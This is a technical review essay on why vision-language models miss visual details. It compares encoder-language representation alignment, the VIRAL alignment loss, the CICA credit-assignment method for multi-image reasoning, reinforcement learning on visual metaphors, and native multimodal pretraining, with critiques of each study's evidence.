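Most vision-language models use an encoder trained on captions, such as CLIP, which has already learned how images of zebras relate to the word "zebra". Gideoni and colleagues report scores for models with caption-trained encoders (79.2% for CLIP itself, 95.3% for a standard LLaVA), but those models had trained on all the concepts. The scores show that the full-data models were sound, but not how a CLIP-based LLaVA would handle a concept missing from its paired data, which is the case that matters most in practice.

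Using CLIP as the vision encoder probably helps only partly, because CLIP learned to match its own text encoder and the adapter must transfer that knowledge to a different language model. The LLaVA model that named so few dog breeds and bird species used CLIP.

On the other hand, Balestriero and LeCun connected vision and language models with very little training on image-text pairs. They joined frozen DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders, which learned from images alone, to a language model they had fine-tuned only on text. They used pairs only to fit a linear map with 1.9 million parameters. The resulting captions scored 0.838 on CIDEr, which measures how many distinctive phrases a caption shares with human-written captions of the same image.

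Balestriero and LeCun also found a rotation without using any image-caption pairs, by matching the overall arrangement of a set of images to that of a set of captions. For photographs from 100 classes, the right class was among the top five guesses 64% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Ordinary language models of up to 8 billion parameters had reached at most 56% on the same benchmark. Every class here is in effect held out, as the zebra was. The task is easier than LLaVA's because it requires picking five names from a list of 100 rather than producing the right word unprompted, and because Balestriero and LeCun had trained their text encoder to treat texts about the same image as alike. But pictures and words evidently share enough structure to name many things without any paired examples. An adapter's performance on a missing concept therefore probably depends on which encoder and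 language model it joins.

### Thirty-seven encoders

To test whether misalignment also causes the better-known failures, Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 LLaVA models that differed only in their vision encoder. They measured each encoder's alignment with the language model by counting shared nearest neighbours. All the encoders have the same architecture and size, so the result cannot be explained by the inflation that affects comparisons between small and large models.

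Models with better-aligned encoders tended to score higher on Winoground (swapped captions), VLMBias (altered animals and logos), BlindTest (simple geometry) and MMVP (image pairs that CLIP confuses, from *Eyes Wide Shut?*). Gideoni and colleagues used Bongard problems (puzzles about what distinguishes two sets of shapes) and OmniSpatial (spatial reasoning) as controls, and found that the correlation with alignment was close to zero on both. They conclude that the pattern is not just due to some encoders being better overall.

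That conclusion is shaky because only 11 of the 37 encoders were standard ones, such as CLIP, DINOv2 and plain image classifiers. The other 26 had been fine-tuned for one job, such as detecting watermarks, deepfakes or closed eyes. Fine-tuning an encoder to detect watermarks may well reduce how well it represents everyday objects, which would lower both its alignment and the scores of the LLaVA model built on it. The alignment score would then be a rough measure of the encoder's overall quality. The controls help less than they seem to, because Bongard problems are very hard for models of this size. If all 37 models scored near chance, no property of the encoder could correlate with the results.

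Counting neighbours is also a coarse measure, and scores of this kind barely change when a single detail in a caption is wrong. Neighbour overlap therefore probably doesn't capture what lets a model notice a third leg. Adding a second measure of each encoder's quality, such as how well probes can read the relevant details from it, would show whether alignment predicts anything beyond encoder quality.

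Gideoni and colleagues showed that misalignment can cause a failure, but they acknowledge as their main limitation that they did not test whether repairing it prevents failures. They expect some failures to come from weak reasoning instead. An earlier version of the work, *Misalignment Between Vision-Language Representations in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a method that matches images with captions without translating directly between their representations. The method does well on a benchmark on which vision-language models do poorly, but because it works around the misalignment, its success does not show that models need deeper alignment.

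### A loss that keeps visual tokens visual

Other researchers have added an explicit alignment term to training. In *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) suspected that the usual training loses visual detail because it corrects a model only on the text it produces. A caption such as "a group of people holding a large flag" gives the model no reason to retain the flag's colour or the number of people. They compared the visual tokens inside LLaVA-1.5 with the output of its CLIP encoder and found that the similarity dropped sharply after the early layers and recovered slightly in the middle layers.

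Their method, VIRAL, adds a second objective during the stage that trains the language model on questions about images:

total error = error in predicting the next word − λ × (average cosine similarity to the target)

The similarity is measured between each visual token at layer 16 of 32, after a small trained conversion, and the matching patch vector from a frozen vision encoder. The weight λ sets how much this similarity counts. The target vectors can come from the model's own CLIP encoder or a different one, such as DINOv2. The model's own encoder stays frozen throughout, so any gain comes from how the adapter and the language model use its output.

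| Test | Usual training | Target: CLIP | Target: DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP (pairs that CLIP confuses) | 28.2% | 29.3% | 33.3% |
| What's Up (spatial relations) | 40.1% | 44.5% | 48.6% |
| CV-Bench, 2D part (counting and position) | 56.8% | 59.5% | 59.7% |

The gain in spatial relations is fairly robust. It appeared at all eight layers tested, with three language models, and when SigLIP 2 replaced CLIP as the encoder. The gain on MMVP is less robust. Aligning layer 16 raised the score by 5 points, but aligning six of the other seven layers left it within two points of the baseline, mostly below. The researchers report results for layer 16, which they chose partly based on these same tests.

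On 788 questions about spatial position, the ordinary model with a SigLIP 2 encoder got 374 right, and 353 after the image patches were shuffled, so it had hardly been using the layout. The VIRAL version got 436 right, and also 353 after shuffling, so its whole advantage over the ordinary model depended on where things were in the picture.

VIRAL makes the visual tokens inside the language model resemble the output of a vision model, which is nearly the opposite of what "deeper alignment" usually means. The best target was DINOv2, which learned without any text. Yoon, Jung and colleagues argue that ordinary training already fits visual features to language efficiently, and loses visual detail by doing so. For spatial relations, then, the problem may be that the visual tokens become too closely fitted to language.

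Gan and colleagues used a similar-looking objective, which arranges captions the way a vision model arranges pictures. It brings the two kinds of representation closer, but its gains were on written tests and were mostly small.

### Giving credit for using several images

Cho and colleagues kept the usual reward but changed which parts of a response receive credit, leaving the encoder and adapter frozen. They started from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model produces several answers to a question, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful responses more likely. This standard method gives every token of a response the same credit, so a correct answer based on one photograph receives as much credit as one based on comparing all of them. Most wrong answers on the ASTERISM test repeat something the model would have said after seeing a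 single image.

Their method, CICA, redistributes the credit among the tokens. For each token, it computes

σ = log P(token, given all the images) − log P(token, given the best single image)

where the best single image is the one that makes that token most likely. Suppose the question is how many different cups appear in two photographs. If the model gives "three" a probability of 0.6 with both photographs but only 0.2 with the first alone and 0.3 with the second alone, σ is log(0.6/0.3), or 0.69. If the second photograph alone already gave 0.6, σ would be 0. Tokens with a high σ get up to nearly twice the usual credit or blame, tokens with a low σ get as little as a twentieth, and the total stays about the same.

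| Training (score on ASTERISM) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 58.7 | 65.7 |
| Equal credit for every token | 41.7 | 57.8 | 66.7 |
| Best of five rival methods | 43.6 | 59.0 | 67.1 |
| CICA | 46.7 | 61.3 | 70.6 |

Cho and colleagues tested whether the link to the images was responsible for the improvement. When they shuffled the values of σ among the tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses, the score fell to 41.3, slightly below equal credit. When they compared each token with the text alone instead of the best single image, the score reached 44.4, but the model gained almost as much with one image visible as with all of them. With unmodified CICA, the gain over equal credit was 5 points larger when all the images were visible than when only one was, so the training specifically improved the use of several images. Scores on ten single-image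 tests stayed level or rose.

The experiment by Cho and colleagues is the cleanest evidence that some failures of integration come from incentives, because the encoder and the adapter produced exactly the same vectors before and after training. It also shows that reinforcement learning helps little by itself, since 22 publicly available variants of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, most of them trained that way, gained at most 1.6 points. The gains from their method are modest, though. The share of wrong answers that repeat a one-image answer fell by at most 7.7 points compared with equal credit, so most wrong answers probably still repeat one. Cho and colleagues also built both the test and the 49,105 training questions. They removed near-duplicate images, but the two sets pose similar kinds of question, so their method may do better on ASTERISM than it would elsewhere.

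### Rewarding the right reading of a metaphor

Reinforcement learning had a much larger effect on visual metaphors. Zhang and colleagues, whose true-false test covers the message of cartoons and posters, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 984 statements about 100 such pictures. The model's true-false score rose from 28% to 70%. It also improved greatly on multiple-choice questions, which it had not been trained on. Training on 1,384 pictures raised the true-false score to 84%.

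Training on the same pictures and statements helped much less when the model learned by imitation. Zhang and colleagues had Claude write out its reasoning for all 984 statements and trained the model to reproduce it. The model's true-false score reached 42%. Since the pictures and statements were identical, the difference must come from how the model learned.

Training could have improved several things, and the experiment does not separate them. Half of the reward was for putting the answer in the required format, so part of the gain may come from better formatting. Results from a larger version of the model also suggest this. Before training, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 33.6 on MMMU, the university-level test, lower than the versions with 3 and 7 billion. Training on metaphors raised its score by 16.2 points, which looks more like the removal of some obstacle to scoring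 than a new grasp of university subjects. In addition, GPT-4.1 wrote all the true-false statements from descriptions of the pictures, so a model could have learned to recognize the typical wording of GPT-4.1's false statements. Testing the trained model without the pictures would show whether it had.

After training, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 32.3 to 35.5 on ten reasoning benchmarks, but only from 72.4 to 72.7 on 14 benchmarks of general visual understanding. Better perception should have raised the understanding scores more, so the model seems to have got better at using what it already saw.

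LLaVA-1.5 gained far less from the same training, rising from 0% to 6% (three of 50 pictures) on the true-false test. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model sometimes gets right, and LLaVA may have got too few right to learn from. The experiment doesn't show whether it lacked the visual detail, the background knowledge or the reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues call their training "end-to-end", meaning that it has no preliminary imitation stage. They do not say whether the vision encoder was frozen, and if it was not, the reward could have changed its geometry. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) compared two ways of training the encoder inside a vision-language model. One was imitation of good answers, and the other was preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same question. The encoders from preference training shared more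 nearest neighbours with language models. Encoders trained with a larger language model attached also had higher alignment scores. Reward and alignment may therefore improve together, so a gain from reinforcement learning is evidence against the need for closer alignment only if the encoder and adapter stayed fixed, as they did for CICA.

### Models trained on images from the start

The most thorough remedy would be to avoid assembling a model from separate parts. An and colleagues argue that assembled models often suffer from "a fundamental blindness to raw sensory signals". *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) argues that late assembly forces rich visual signals into an existing language space, and reports that introducing images early prevents what it calls vision laziness. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) removes the vision encoder and feeds image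 patches through a single linear layer into a model that learns images and text together.

Brown and colleagues found that an encoder trained from scratch with the language model did no better than a pretrained one when the language model also started untrained. When they instead started from a language model already trained on text, as is usual, the encoder trained from scratch did better than the pretrained encoder, MetaCLIP, mostly on reading text, charts and visual detail. This was true even though the comparison did not count the training MetaCLIP had already received. They suggest that a new encoder can learn features that suit the language model from its first update, whereas a language model that already relies on text has to reshape MetaCLIP's features. Of the experiments covered here, this one comes closest to showing that training the two parts together improves answers by making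 them fit better. That fit is functional alignment, and it did not require the two parts to have similar geometry beforehand.

Another experiment gave images their own copies of the language model's layers. Copying the first eight layers worked about as well as an encoder. Copying all of them did worse, despite adding 3.5 times as many image-only parameters. Images seem to benefit from separate processing early on and from sharing the later layers with text.

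The native approach that *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes trains a model on images and text from the start, with patches and words in one sequence, but the training error counts only the text. Such a model also lacks an incentive to keep the colour of the flag. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to generate images, so that images supplied their own training signal. They found that vision needs far more data than language does, which may be another reason why a model trained on images can still be weak at seeing.

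Native training has not removed the tendency to answer from a single image either. Qwen3.5-9B was trained on images and text from early on, yet most of its wrong answers on ASTERISM still repeated an answer based on one image. The share was somewhat lower than for the assembled Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the newer model is better in many other ways, so early training may explain little of the difference. CICA raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 4.9 points.

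### Which failures respond to what

Better functional alignment helps a model that fails to name something familiar. The model needs either captioned examples of the thing, apparently only a few, or an encoder and a language model that training has already fitted to each other. Similar geometry makes this easier but is not required, since ordinary LLaVA names most common objects despite the mismatch between its encoder and language model.

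Models got better at spatial relations when VIRAL trained their visual tokens to keep more of the information a vision model extracts. The fault was in the visual path, and bringing those tokens closer to words might make it worse. Models got better at combining several images when training shifted credit towards the tokens that needed more than one image, with the encoder and adapter unchanged. They also got better at interpreting metaphors in images when trained with a checkable reward, but the encoder's role in that improvement is unknown.

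Errors in counting extra legs are the hardest to attribute to either poor alignment or a weak incentive to use the image. The correlation across 37 encoders points to alignment. But Zhou and colleagues greatly raised a small model's accuracy on such pictures by fine-tuning only its language-model part, which points to the incentive. The fine-tuning result deserves more weight because it comes from an intervention, though the model may have memorized some answers. Both explanations could be true if a poor encoder fails to represent the extra leg in some pictures and the language model disregards it in others.
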